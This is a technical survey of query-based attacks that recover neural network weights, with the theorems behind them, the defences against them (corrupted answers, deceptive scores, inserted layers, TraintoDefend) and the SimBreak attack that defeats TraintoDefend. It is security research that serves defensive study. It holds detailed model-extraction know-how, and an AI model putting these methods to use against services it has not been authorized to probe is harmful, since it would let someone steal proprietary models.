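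Wang and colleagues need only two conditions on the inputs. Inputs that clearly activate the best neuron must be spread over all directions, and very large inputs must be rare. The chance that an input exceeds r in any given direction must fall at least as fast as r⁻⁵. These conditions allow discrete inputs, such as random strings of +1 and −1, which earlier proofs excluded. The more common large inputs are, the more examples the attacker needs. If the chance falls as r⁻⁸, the number of examples grows as 1/√ε instead of as a power of log(1/ε).

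The argument is weak for neurons that are rarely active. With an offset of −3, the pull on the weight direction is only about 0.00135δ, because only 0.135% of the inputs contribute. Errors of size 0.01 could then balance the pull at a distance of about 7, which is too large to be a useful bound for a weight vector of length one.

### Neurons that are rarely active

Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma credit two papers from 2024 and 2025 with the first efficient algorithms that reach error O(opt) + ε for every offset when the inputs are Gaussian. These algorithms try many pairs of values for the offset and the length of the weight vector, and search for the vector's direction separately for each pair.

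The search for the direction needs a good starting point. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma proved that gradient descent on the squared error succeeds if the angle θ between the starting direction and the true one satisfies sin(θ/2) ≤ 1/t, where t is the distance from the origin to the boundary. For t = 3, this allows an angle of about 39 degrees. The useful part of the gradient is sin θ times the share of inputs that activate both the guess and the true neuron, and this share falls quickly as the angle grows. If opt is 10⁻⁶, false answers can change the gradient by up to about 0.00005. At 39 degrees, the useful part is about 0.0002, so the descent moves in roughly the right direction. At 90 degrees, it is about 0.000002, and the false answers can reverse the direction.

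Even with correct answers, learning an arbitrary ReLU neuron with d inputs to within error ε takes about d/ε random examples, up to logarithmic factors. For the neuron with offset −3, ε has to be below about 0.0001 to rule out the constant function zero. With 100 inputs, that means on the order of a million examples. An attacker who can choose the queries needs far fewer.

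## Fitting one neuron with chosen queries and corrupted answers

When the answers are correct, an attacker who chooses the queries only has to search for one active input instead of about d. *Robust Regression of General ReLUs with Queries* (Diakonikolas et al., NeurIPS 2025) proves that most of this saving remains when an adversary chooses the answers.

### The guarantee

The attacker may query any point. The adversary knows the neuron's weights and fixes the service's answering rule in advance. The rule can include randomness, return the same false answer every time, or falsify a whole region. It can't change in response to the attacker's earlier queries.

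As before, opt averages the errors over Gaussian inputs, but the attacker's queries don't have to be Gaussian. An adversary can therefore falsify the answers to inputs that are rare under the Gaussian distribution without raising opt much, even if the attacker sends many such queries.

Let p be the active fraction of the best-fitting neuron, which the theorem takes to be at most one half, and let R be an upper bound on the length of its weight vector. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that

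d·polylog(R²/ε) + Õ(min{1/p, R²/ε})

queries are enough to find, with high probability, a neuron with error O(opt) + ε. Here polylog means some fixed power of the logarithm, and the tilde hides factors of the same kind. The computing time is polynomial in d and the number of queries.

The term with d comes from finding the d weights, and 1/p comes from searching for an active input. If p is below about ε/R², the neuron's outputs are so small on average that the constant function zero already has an error of about ε. The attacker can therefore stop after about R²/ε queries without finding an active input and return zero. R is squared because the error is squared, so doubling all the outputs has the same effect as requiring a quarter of the error.

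For neurons that are active on at least half of the inputs, earlier algorithms already needed only about d·polylog(1/ε) random examples, so no gap remained.

### From numbers to a rough direction

Suppose for now that the weight vector has length one and that the attacker knows the distance t from the origin to the boundary, so the offset is −t. The algorithm first labels each answer "active" if it is above a small cutoff proportional to 1/t, and "inactive" otherwise.

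This limits how many labels the adversary can falsify. For example, when t = 3, p is 0.135%. With a cutoff of 0.03 and opt = 10⁻⁸, the adversary needs an error of more than 0.03 to make an inactive input look active, or to hide an active input whose correct output is above 0.06. Each such error adds at least 0.00045 to the squared error, weighted by how common the input is, so the adversary can make such errors on at most 0.0022% of inputs, or 1.6% of the active fraction. The remaining risk comes from active inputs with outputs below 0.06, which make up 18% of the active fraction. A lower cutoff would shrink this group but let the adversary falsify labels with smaller errors.

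The attacker now has to learn a halfspace with a few false labels, a problem that Diakonikolas and colleagues had solved in their earlier work on halfspaces. The attacker sends random Gaussian queries until one, x₀, has the label "active". The next queries are

√(1 − 1/t²)·x₀ + z/t,

where z is a new Gaussian vector each time. A typical active input lies about 0.28 beyond the boundary when t = 3. Around such a point, 61% of these queries are active, compared with 0.135% of ordinary Gaussian inputs. The attacker averages the vectors z, counting those that led to active inputs as positive and the others as negative, and the average points roughly along the weight vector. With correct labels and t = 3, about 2.6 queries per input dimension bring the typical error down to 39 degrees.

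Shrinking x₀ slightly before adding z/t keeps the queries at about the length of ordinary Gaussian inputs, where false answers use up much of the adversary's limited allowance. x₀ is chosen at random because an adversary could falsify every label around one particular point, and an attacker who started there would learn nothing. The adversary can't do this around most active inputs. If the false labels amount to 1% of the active fraction, then with probability at least one half, at most 5% of the labels around x₀ are false.

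The published method has further steps for neurons that are active very rarely. For these neurons it may succeed only about once in log(1/p) attempts, so the attacker repeats it.

### Why the start has to be within about 1/t

The next stage queries inputs that activate the current guess and compares the answers with the guess's outputs. These queries are useful only if many of them also activate the true neuron.

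Let θ be the angle between the guess and the true direction. An input on the guess's boundary has position t·cos θ + s·sin θ along the true weight vector, where s is a standard Gaussian. The true neuron is active if this position exceeds t, which happens when s is greater than t·tan(θ/2). For t = 3 and θ = 39°, s has to exceed 1.06, which has a probability of 14%. At 90°, s has to exceed 3, which has a probability of 0.135%, the same as for a random input.

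The condition sin(θ/2) ≤ 1/t from the previous section limits the angle θ to about 2/t. At that angle, t·tan(θ/2) stays close to 1, however large t is. Diakonikolas and colleagues use the condition to prove that at least 2% of the inputs that activate the guess also activate the true neuron.

### Improving the direction

The attacker can directly sample an input that activates the guess w. They draw a number above t from the tail of the Gaussian distribution, use it as the position along w, and add a random Gaussian vector u at right angles to w. They subtract the service's answer from the guess's output, multiply the difference by u, and average the results over many queries. They then move w slightly in the direction opposite to this average and rescale it to length one to get the next guess. This is projected gradient descent, restricted to the guess's active region.

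For example, suppose t = 3, the guess is (1, 0), and the true direction is 20 degrees away, at (0.940, 0.342):

| Query | Guess's output | Correct answer | Difference times second input |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3.3, 1) | 0.3 | 0.443 | −0.143 |
| (3.3, −1) | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 |

The average is −0.22, so the attacker raises the second weight, which is correct.

Ordinary Gaussian inputs would give the same direction on average, but only one in 740 would activate the guess. The useful part of the average would be 740 times smaller, so measuring it would take far more queries. Inside the active region, the differences shrink along with the angle, because a ReLU neuron's output can't change faster than its weighted sum. Measuring the direction therefore doesn't get harder as the guess improves. Each round takes about d queries, up to logarithmic factors, and reduces the angle by a constant factor, so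 the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). The attacker also splits the measurements into groups and takes a median of the groups' averages, so a few very large values can't distort the result.

False answers can shift the average by at most √(2·opt/p). With opt = 10⁻⁸ and t = 3, this bound is about 0.004, so the guess should keep improving until the angle is roughly 0.004 radians, or 0.2 degrees.

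The proof guarantees much less than this estimate. With its published constants, it bounds the final error only by about 50,000 times opt. In the example, that bound is 0.0005, which is larger than the 0.0001 error of the constant function zero. The large constant comes mostly from assuming an overlap of one in 50 throughout. At small angles the two active regions overlap almost completely, so the true constant should be far smaller, but the theorem doesn't establish how much smaller.

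### When the length and the threshold are unknown

The earlier algorithms for random examples repeat their search for every pair of candidate values for the weight vector's length r and the distance t, and the number of pairs grows as a power of R/ε. Repeating the queries that often would cancel the saving, so Diakonikolas and colleagues start from a much coarser grid, whose size grows only as a power of log(R/ε). For the length, they use values that double each time, with a few finer steps in between, so twenty doublings cover the range from one millionth to one.

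One of the pairs is close enough to set the cutoff and find a rough direction, but not to give the final neuron. The algorithm must improve r, t and the direction together. Ordinary gradient descent on all the parameters is unreliable when t is large, because the distance between two sets of parameters poorly predicts how much their outputs differ. With t = 3, turning the weight vector by 0.01 radians causes an error of about 7 × 10⁻⁸. Multiplying the neuron's output by 1.03 changes the parameters about nine times as much but causes nearly the same error, 9 × 10⁻⁸, so false answers that hide one change could also hide the other.

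The algorithm therefore updates the direction separately from r and t. In each round, it first estimates two averages over the guess's active region: the difference between the guess and the answers, and that difference multiplied by the position along w. If these are large, it adjusts r and t until they are small. This takes few queries because there are only two unknowns. It then uses about d queries to update the direction. Errors in r and t make the direction measurements noisier without biasing them. Because an error in the direction does bias r and t, the algorithm keeps both errors under a common limit, which it lowers by a constant factor each round.

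Even so, r and t remain hard to estimate separately. For t = 3 and r = 1, the positions of active inputs along w average 3.28 and typically vary by only 0.27. Raising the length by 0.1 while lowering the offset by 0.328 typically changes the outputs by only about 0.03, because the two changes nearly cancel. Raising the length alone would change them by about 0.33. The algorithm ends by picking r and t at random from a small grid around its estimates. One of the grid points is good enough, and the attacker can repeat the procedure until some run has probably chosen it.

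### Choosing among the candidates

These repetitions produce a list of candidate neurons, most of which may be wrong. The usual way to choose is to compare each candidate with the answers to random queries, which would take on the order of 1/ε² queries, or 100 million for ε = 0.0001. Most of these queries would be wasted, because two candidates with t = 3 can differ only where at least one of them is active, which is at most 0.27% of inputs.

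Diakonikolas and colleagues instead draw inputs with probability proportional to the Gaussian density times the squared difference between the two candidates' outputs. At each input, the attacker measures how far the answer lies above or below the midpoint of the two outputs. If the candidates return 0.2 and 0.6 and the service returns 0.5, the answer is above the midpoint of 0.4 and counts in favour of the second candidate. Dividing the result by the difference between the outputs corrects for the unequal sampling, so the average still shows which candidate has the smaller error over Gaussian inputs. It also keeps the variance low, even when the candidates differ on very few inputs.

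The attacker makes this comparison for every pair of candidates and records the clear wins. Small errors can produce a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The algorithm therefore finds a group whose members are not beaten by any candidate outside it, and returns any one of them. The returned candidate's squared error is provably at most 25 times that of the best candidate. The number of queries depends only on the length of the list, which is a power of a logarithm.

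### What any attacker must spend

Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no algorithm can do much better, even with unlimited computing time. For a weight vector of length at most one, any learner that reaches an error noticeably below p needs at least 1/p^(1−o(1)) + d queries, up to logarithmic factors, where o(1) tends to zero as d grows.

The d term applies even when every answer is correct, because each query reveals at most the component of the weight vector along that query. After d/2 queries, the part of the vector that is still unknown typically accounts for about half of its squared length, and no method can predict that part's effect on new inputs.

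The 1/p term arises because the service can falsify its answers to queries far from the origin, and it can do this with very little corruption. With d = 1,000, the average squared length of a Gaussian input is 1,000, and fewer than one input in a billion exceeds 1,300. If the service returns zero for all these longer inputs, opt hardly changes, but the attacker has to search closer to the origin. At a squared length of 1,300, a neuron with p = 0.001 is active on about 0.34% of inputs, so the search takes about 300 queries instead of 1/p = 1,000. This remaining advantage is why the exponent is slightly below one, and it disappears as d grows.

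### Free queries against a fixed pool

An attacker may be unable to construct inputs, for example because the service accepts only genuine photographs. The attacker can then query only inputs from a pool of m random ones. Learning theorists call these label queries, and use the term membership queries when the attacker can query any input.

If the boundary passes through the origin, efficient algorithms can learn the halfspace from a pool with about d·log(1/ε) label queries, even when some labels are false. But when p is small, learning from a pool takes at least about d/(p log m) label queries, even when every label is correct. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that about min{1/p, 1/ε} + d·polylog(1/ε) membership queries are enough for an error of O(opt) + ε, where error now means the share of wrong labels.

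The lower bound comes from counting. To learn the halfspace, the attacker must be able to find many active inputs in the pool, say k. Because the pool's inputs are nearly at right angles to each other, the chance that a random halfspace activates k given inputs is only about pᵏ, ignoring logarithms. With r queries, there are at most (er/k)ᵏ ways to place the k successes, where e ≈ 2.718. The chance of finding k active inputs is therefore at most about (epr/k)ᵏ, which is tiny unless r is at least about k/p. The argument works for k up to roughly d/log m, which gives the bound.

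For a ReLU neuron, an active answer also gives the value of w·x + b, and the attacker could use it to choose the next query. This makes the possible sequences of queries and answers much harder to count, but Diakonikolas and colleagues extended the argument to this case.

The table compares the leading terms for d = 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms:

| Active fraction p | Any query, 1/p + d | Pool only, d/p |
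|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1,010 | 10,000 |
| 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0.000001 | 1,001,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

For p = 0.001, free queries save a factor of 500, and the saving approaches a factor of d as p falls. But with a pool of a billion inputs, log m is about 21, which lowers the pool's figure for p = 0.001 to about 48,000. The algorithm for free queries also has logarithmic factors, with powers that the theorem doesn't specify, so these figures don't predict how many queries a real attack would take.

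An attacker who already has some active examples can use even fewer queries. For halfspaces, Diakonikolas and colleagues showed that a small number of random active examples, growing only with a power of log(1/ε), removes the 1/p term. In the ReLU algorithm, that term comes only from finding a rough direction, so random active examples should remove it there too. The examples have to be random because the service may have falsified all the answers around a particular example, such as a spammer's blocked message.

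The halfspace algorithm finds the boundary's exact position by bisection, using queries in a thin strip around it. This is unsafe for ReLU regression because a neuron's outputs are close to zero near its boundary. With t = 3 and opt = 10⁻⁸, an adversary can return zero for every input within 0.02 of the boundary without exceeding the allowed error, so the boundary appears 0.02 farther out. The ReLU algorithm avoids this by averaging over the whole active region.

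### Limits of the theorem

If every answer is correct, opt is zero and the attacker can make ε arbitrarily small, while the number of queries grows only with a power of log(1/ε). With false answers, the theorem doesn't guarantee the exact weights, even when most answers are correct. An attacker could use the query algorithm to find the active region and then apply L1 regression there, which does recover the weights if fewer than 23.9% of the answers are false and the others are exact. Diakonikolas and colleagues don't analyse this combination.

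The theorem also measures errors only on Gaussian inputs. Photographs make up a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values. A service could give wrong answers to all photographs and correct answers to all other queries, and opt would still be almost zero. The attacker would recover the neuron accurately, but the copy would not match the service's answers to photographs.

The guarantee also doesn't extend to a hidden layer. Suppose a network adds the outputs of two neurons that have no offsets and have perpendicular weight vectors of length one. The algorithm fits a single neuron and treats everything that neuron can't reproduce as false answers. Even if the service answers every query correctly, opt is about 0.09. A function that always outputs zero has an error of 0.66, which is less than eight times opt, so it could satisfy the guarantee without revealing either neuron.

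## Corrupted answers and other defences for whole networks

An attack on a whole network combines millions of answers, and recovering each layer depends on the results for the layers before it. Robust regression protects a single fit, but an attack also searches for boundaries, groups measurements and decides signs by vote. False answers can disrupt any of these steps.

### How isolated errors spread

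Suppose a service changes a random 1% of its answers by arbitrary amounts. The 2020 attack on the 784-128-1 network used 3 million queries, so about 30,000 of the answers would be false.

When 1% of answers are false, they spoil more than 1% of measurements, because each measurement combines several answers. Comparing the slopes on two sides of a boundary takes four answers, two for each slope. All four are correct with probability 0.99⁴, so false answers spoil about 3.9% of these comparisons. Measuring a gradient for a network with 784 inputs takes 1,568 answers, two for each input. All of them are correct with probability 0.99¹⁵⁶⁸, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁷, so an attacker would need about 7 million attempts on average to get one correct gradient.

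If each input has its own pair of answers, only about 16 of a spoiled gradient's 784 entries are wrong on average. A wrong answer does more damage when several measurements share it. For neuron A in the example network, the three-answer formula used f(−0.5, 0) = 1 for both weights and gave jumps of 12 and 6. If the service returns 1.5 for that query, the formula gives 2 and −4. In deeper layers, the 2020 attack steps in random directions and solves one system of equations for all the weights, so a single false answer can change every weight.

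A false answer can also misdirect a bisection. In the earlier search for neuron A's boundary at x₁ = −0.5, the attacker started from (−1, 0) and (2, 0) and learned only whether the neuron was active at each point. If the service falsely reports that the neuron is inactive at the midpoint (0.5, 0), the attacker discards the half that contains the boundary. Every later answer is correctly "active", so the search converges to x₁ = 0.5, where there is no boundary. With 1% false answers, a bisection of 42 steps has a 34% chance of containing at least one. An error in a late step does little harm because the remaining interval is short.

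### Robust methods for each stage

The table pairs each stage of an attack with a method that could protect that stage. These pairings are inferred from results about the separate stages, and the combined attack has not been tested.

| Stage | Possible method | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Finding critical points | Repeated votes or noisy bisection | Errors that change between repeated or neighbouring queries |
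| Measuring a gradient | L1 regression | Queries inside one linear region |
| Combining signatures | Median of each weight across a group | Correct grouping |
| Finding signs | Majority vote over many critical points | A clear majority |
| Fitting the output layer | L1 regression | Accurate hidden layers |

In the 42-step bisection, sending each query three times and taking the majority answer lowers the chance of at least one wrong step from 34% to about 1.2%. Noisy bisection uses fewer queries. The attacker assigns a probability to every possible position of the boundary and queries the point with half the probability on each side. Each answer raises the probability on one side without ruling out the other, so later correct answers can outweigh a false one.

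The attacker should estimate gradients by fitting the answers directly, rather than differences between them. Each equation then contains one answer, so 1% false answers produce 1% false equations. L1 regression tolerates up to 23.9% false equations for Gaussian queries. If each equation combined four separate answers, random errors would reach that limit at only 6.6% false answers. L1 regression also tolerates a few queries that accidentally cross a boundary, since each of these produces a false equation too.

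The median helps once the attacker has several signatures of the same neuron. Suppose five signatures of neuron A, scaled so that the first weight is 1, have second weights of −0.5, −0.5, 3.1, −0.5 and −0.5. Their mean is 0.22, but their median is the correct −0.5. If the attacker measures each jump with four answers, each scaled weight depends on eight answers and is wrong 7.7% of the time. With five signatures per neuron, the expected number of wrong weights after taking medians is at most about 410 of the 100,352 in the first layer of a 784-128-1 network. With 21 signatures, the expected number falls to about 0.01.

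When corruption is persistent, repeating a query returns the same false answer, so taking a majority vote doesn't help. The attacker can instead query neighbouring points, spaced much more closely than the current uncertainty about the boundary, but this helps only if their errors are independent. If the service falsifies a whole neighbourhood consistently, the answers describe a smooth, plausible but wrong function, and no method based only on those answers can distinguish it from the true one.

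Errors left in one layer also give the attacker wrong inputs for the next, and L1 regression does not tolerate wrong inputs. The attacker would have to check each layer before continuing, for example by testing whether the slope changes at newly predicted critical points.

### The nearest proved result

A limited literature search found no attack, proved or tested, that recovers a whole network's weights when a small share of the answers is arbitrarily false. The one-neuron query theorem of Diakonikolas and colleagues doesn't provide one, because it treats every other neuron's contribution as an error.

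*Agnostically Learning Multi-index Models with Queries* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives the nearest guarantee. The adversary fixes an answer for every possible input in advance, so all the corruption can be persistent. For ReLU networks with ℓ layers of at most S neurons and weights of limited size, the algorithm finds a function whose squared error over Gaussian inputs is at most opt + ε, where opt is the error of the best such network.

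The algorithm sends many random queries near a chosen point, multiplies each answer by its query's displacement from that point, and averages the results. If the answers follow 12x₁ − 6x₂ + 7, the average is proportional to the gradient, (12, −6). The algorithm repeats this at many points and keeps the directions in which the gradients tend to be large. It then fits a polynomial that depends only on those directions.

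A polynomial predicts the network's outputs but has no neurons, so the attacker doesn't obtain the weights. The directions narrow the possible weights only when the first layer has fewer neurons than inputs. In the two-input example, the weight vectors of A and B span the whole plane, so the attacker learns nothing about either from the directions.

The running time is polynomial in the number of inputs but exponential in some power of ℓS/ε. Even if the exponent were only ℓS/ε, a network with 16 hidden neurons and ε = 0.1 would take about 2¹⁶⁰, or 10⁴⁸, steps. There is evidence that part of this running time is unavoidable. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that an algorithm that could always find a single ReLU neuron with error opt + ε in time polynomial in d and 1/ε would refute the small-set expansion hypothesis, the conjecture that a certain graph problem is hard. The faster one-neuron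 algorithm avoids this obstacle because it only guarantees an error within a constant multiple of opt.

### Flipping labels

The simplest way for a service to corrupt its answers is to return the wrong label at random. For two-class models, Chandrasekaran and colleagues proved that an attacker can defeat this defence by repeating each query and taking the most common label, if each label is wrong with a probability below 1/2 and the service makes a new random choice each time it answers. At 1/2 or above, this attack fails, but the service is also useless to its customers.

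They tested the defence on a halfspace with 64 inputs, trained on images of digits. With no labels flipped, an attack recovered the weight vector, scaled to length one, to within 10⁻⁴ using 900 queries, which cost $0.09 at Amazon's price of $0.0001 per query. With 40% of the labels flipped, their bound for majority voting is about 2 million queries if the added chance of failure is 1%. A noise-tolerant search, which splits the problem into many low-dimensional ones and requires the flipping probability in advance, needed 36,546 queries and cost $3.65. The defence added $3.56 to the cost of the attack, while a customer who sent each query once would receive a wrong label 40% of the time.

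With many classes, voting can work even when most labels are wrong. If a service with ten classes returns the correct class 40% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random, each wrong class appears less than 7% of the time.

A service can do better by making errors only where they hinder an attacker. Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang proposed such a defence in 2014. The service learns a Gaussian distribution of weight vectors that all classify the training data well, and draws a new vector for each query. The vectors nearly always agree on inputs far from the decision boundary, but close to it the label is almost random. Customers therefore lose little accuracy, while attacks that bisect towards the boundary send most of their queries where the labels are unreliable. Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that labels there were wrong about half the time on average, which defeats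 both voting and the noise-tolerant search.

They then broke the defence by avoiding the boundary. Their attacker sends random points from a sphere, adds the points labelled positive and subtracts the others. Most random points have reliable labels, so the resulting vector has roughly the same direction as the average weight vector. Reaching an error of about 0.1 took at most 10,000 queries, or $1. Reaching 0.001 took about 10 million, or $1,000, because the number of queries needed for an error of ε grows with 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). The defence therefore made precise recovery far more expensive but did not prevent it. These results are for halfspaces through the origin. Random points would not be enough for a hidden layer, where the attacker needs to find individual boundaries.

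### Deceptive scores

A service can also keep its labels correct and falsify the probabilities that accompany them. Lee, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations*, replace each probability y with

y − β·(σ(γ·ln(y/(1 − y))) − 1/2),

and rescale the results so that they add up to 1. Here σ is the S-shaped curve from logistic regression, and β and γ control the size and shape of the change. With two classes, β = 1 and γ = 0.5, a true probability of 90% comes back as 65%, but one of 99% comes back as 58%. A true probability of about 67% also comes back as 58%, so an attacker can't simply reverse the formula.

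The defence worked well against an attacker who trained a copy on the returned scores. After 19,200 queries with CIFAR-10 photographs, the copy agreed with the original on 82% of test images without the defence and 40% with it. Lee and colleagues also tried attackers who knew about the defence. Agreement was 10% when the attacker added the same formula to the copy, 22% when the attacker trained a separate network to undo the distortion, and 78% when the attacker ignored the scores and used only the labels. Labels carry less information than scores, so reaching the same agreement took four times as many queries on CIFAR-10 and about 64 times as many on handwritten digits.

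Honest users kept nearly all of the accuracy, which fell from 75% to 73% on CIFAR-10 and did not change on the other five datasets. But the scores lost most of their meaning. On the handwritten digits, the average error was 0.17 for each of ten classes, so the service moved about 85% of the total probability to the wrong classes. A digit the model had recognised with near certainty could come back with a score of about 15%. A hospital or bank could not rely on these scores to decide when a person should check a result.

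The experiments measured agreement between trained copies, not recovery of weights. A cryptanalytic attack that uses only labels would get the same answers with or without the defence wherever the defence preserves the label. The distortion is also a fixed function of the scores, so a ReLU neuron's boundary still produces a corner in the output at the same place. Output rounding is weak too, because attackers can use wider steps or rely only on labels.

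### False answers to unusual inputs

Other defences try to treat attackers and customers differently. Kariyappa and Qureshi's adaptive misinformation, as described by Zhao and colleagues, gives incorrect predictions for inputs that don't resemble the model's normal data. In *Isolation and Induction*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2023) train a single network to be accurate on normal inputs and uninformative on unusual ones. During training, they simulate an attacker's copy and adjust the network so that the copy learns as little as possible. Their method reduced the accuracy of stolen copies by up to 48% and ran up to 25 times faster than competing defences, many of which use extra software to check or modify every answer.

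These methods assume that the attacker lacks realistic inputs. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that copying is generally inevitable if the attacker's queries are close enough to the normal data and the budget is large enough. The service may also mistake customers for attackers if their inputs are genuine but unusual, such as scans from a clinic with a new type of scanner.

Weight-recovery attacks seem especially exposed, since they send arbitrary numbers that look nothing like photographs. If a separate detector triggers the false answers, the attacker would have to work with small changes to realistic inputs, which switch fewer neurons on or off. Training the network itself to give false answers should protect less against these attacks, because the same weights still produce the answers to unusual inputs. If the network returns raw outputs, those answers still contain the corners that reveal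 the weights. A limited search found no published test of either prediction.

Attackers can also try to repair the scores before using them. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) describes smoothing, an attack that averages the predictions for several altered versions of an input. *QUEEN* (2024) presents a defence that perturbs scores, and treats D-DAE and pBayes, two methods for reconstructing the clean scores, as the greatest threats to it. For language models, *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (2026) tests attackers who paraphrase the protected text, or translate it into French and back, before training on it. This can weaken a hidden watermark but may also remove details that the copy needs. All three papers concern copying a network's behaviour rather than recovering its weights. Smoothing is too crude for weight recovery, because a shifted or flipped image has a different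 true output, and averaging these outputs hides the small changes in slope that the attacker wants to measure.

### Adding false boundaries

A service can change the network instead of its answers. In *A Protection against the Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Chabanne, Despiegel and Guiga (2020) insert small convolutional networks between existing layers. Each takes some of a layer's outputs and passes them on almost unchanged, so the predictions stay mostly the same. But the extra ReLUs add boundaries that the attacker has to separate from the original ones.

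An insert that copied its input perfectly would give little protection. Chabanne and colleagues explain that its boundaries would tend to lie far from the original ones, or so close and nearly parallel to them that an attacker wouldn't notice the difference. They therefore train the inserts to add a little random noise, and they restrict some of the inserts' parameters. The inserts add computation to every answer and slightly reduce accuracy.

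To an attacker, the protected network is a deeper ReLU network. It would be harder to recover, since existing attacks work less well on deeper networks, but an attacker who succeeded would have a working copy that includes the inserts. Chabanne and colleagues also suggest changing the inserts between queries. Nearby answers would then come from slightly different functions, so the attacker would face noise that varies between queries, which averaging can reduce.

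### Training neurons to be alike

Kurian and Aysu (2025), in *Train to Defend*, presented the first defence aimed specifically at cryptanalytic weight recovery, at the NeurIPS conference. Their method, TraintoDefend, changes only the training. It adds a penalty to the usual training objective:

task error + λ·(sum of squared differences between neurons' weights).

A larger λ pushes the neurons in a layer closer together. The deployed network has the same size and speed as before. Kurian and Aysu argue that protecting the first layer is enough, because attacks can't recover later layers without the first.

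The defence relies on the fact that an attacker can measure only the combined jump of two identical neurons. Two neurons with similar but not identical weights behave differently only in the narrow region between their boundaries. Kurian and Aysu took the share of the input space in this region as the attack's chance of success. In a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, this share fell from 0.74 to 0.0017 for the least similar pair.

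The tests covered 13 configurations, seven trained on handwritten digits and six on random data. The existing attack took between 14 minutes and about four hours on the unprotected networks and did not succeed on any of the protected ones within 48 hours. The accuracy of the digit classifiers changed by less than one percentage point, and three of the seven became slightly more accurate. The times for the unprotected networks probably cover only the first layer, because the parameter counts listed with them match that layer alone. For example, the network with eight layers of 16 neurons is listed with 12,560 parameters, which is the number in its first layer (784·16 + 16).

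The success probability is the wrong measure, because an attacker searches for points on a boundary and takes tiny steps there, rather than waiting for random inputs to fall between two boundaries. Suppose neuron A, with w·x + b = 2x₁ − x₂ + 1, has a near twin with 2.02x₁ − x₂ + 1. At A's critical point (−0.5, 0), the twin's value is −0.01, so a step along x₁ has to be longer than about 0.005 before the twin switches too. With a step of 10⁻⁵, the attacker measures A alone, even if random inputs rarely fall between the two boundaries.

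Kurian and Aysu wrote that their defence "does not improve the theoretical security" and that the attack failed when grouping critical points. The attack keeps collecting points until the number of groups equals the number of neurons. In the protected networks, it always found too few groups, so it continued until time ran out.

### How SimBreak separated the neurons

In November 2026 Wu and colleagues showed that the grouping rule had caused the failure. As described earlier, similar neurons almost never switched together at small step sizes, so the individual signatures were sound. The old rule, however, linked signatures of different neurons even when only a few of their weights agreed.

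False links also form chains. If one signature of neuron 1 matches one of neuron 2, and another of neuron 2 matches one of neuron 3, all the signatures of the three neurons end up in one group. Collecting more points makes this worse, because new signatures can add false links but never remove one. Wu and colleagues found 83 false links in a protected network with 8 neurons in the first layer, 337 with 16 neurons, 12,338 with 32 and 50,074 with 64. False links involved every neuron in all four networks.

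They then tested their replacement rule, SimBreak, which compares all the weights and the offsets, on six protected models that Kurian and Aysu had released. The share of first-layer signatures recovered rose from 0% to 100% on every model, with a relative error of at most 2 × 10⁻⁷. The attack needed about 27 to 200 critical points per model. The networks had not changed, so the defence had not hidden the information needed for this step.

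SimBreak has not produced a complete copy of a protected network. Wu and colleagues tested only the signatures of the first layer, not the signs or any later layer. Similar neurons could still make the signs harder to find. An attacker can determine first-layer signs by changing one neuron's w·x + b at a time, but when weight vectors are nearly parallel, this takes larger steps and magnifies errors in the weights.

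Making the neurons even more alike wouldn't necessarily help the service. The attacker can replace identical neurons with a single one in the copy, and merging neurons too similar to measure separately causes only a small error in the layer's contribution. More similar neurons also limit what the layer can compute, which eventually reduces accuracy.

A service could train its neurons to be similar and also give occasional false answers. SimBreak finds the scale between two signatures by least squares, so a very large error in one weight could prevent two signatures of the same neuron from matching. The old rule would ignore that error, but it confuses similar neurons. An attacker could try an intermediate rule that takes the median ratio of the weights as the scale and requires, say, 90% of the weights to agree. At 1% false answers, about 4% of the measured jumps in each signature would be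 wrong, so two signatures of the same neuron would usually match. Signatures of different neurons might also match, depending on how many of their weights the training had made nearly equal.
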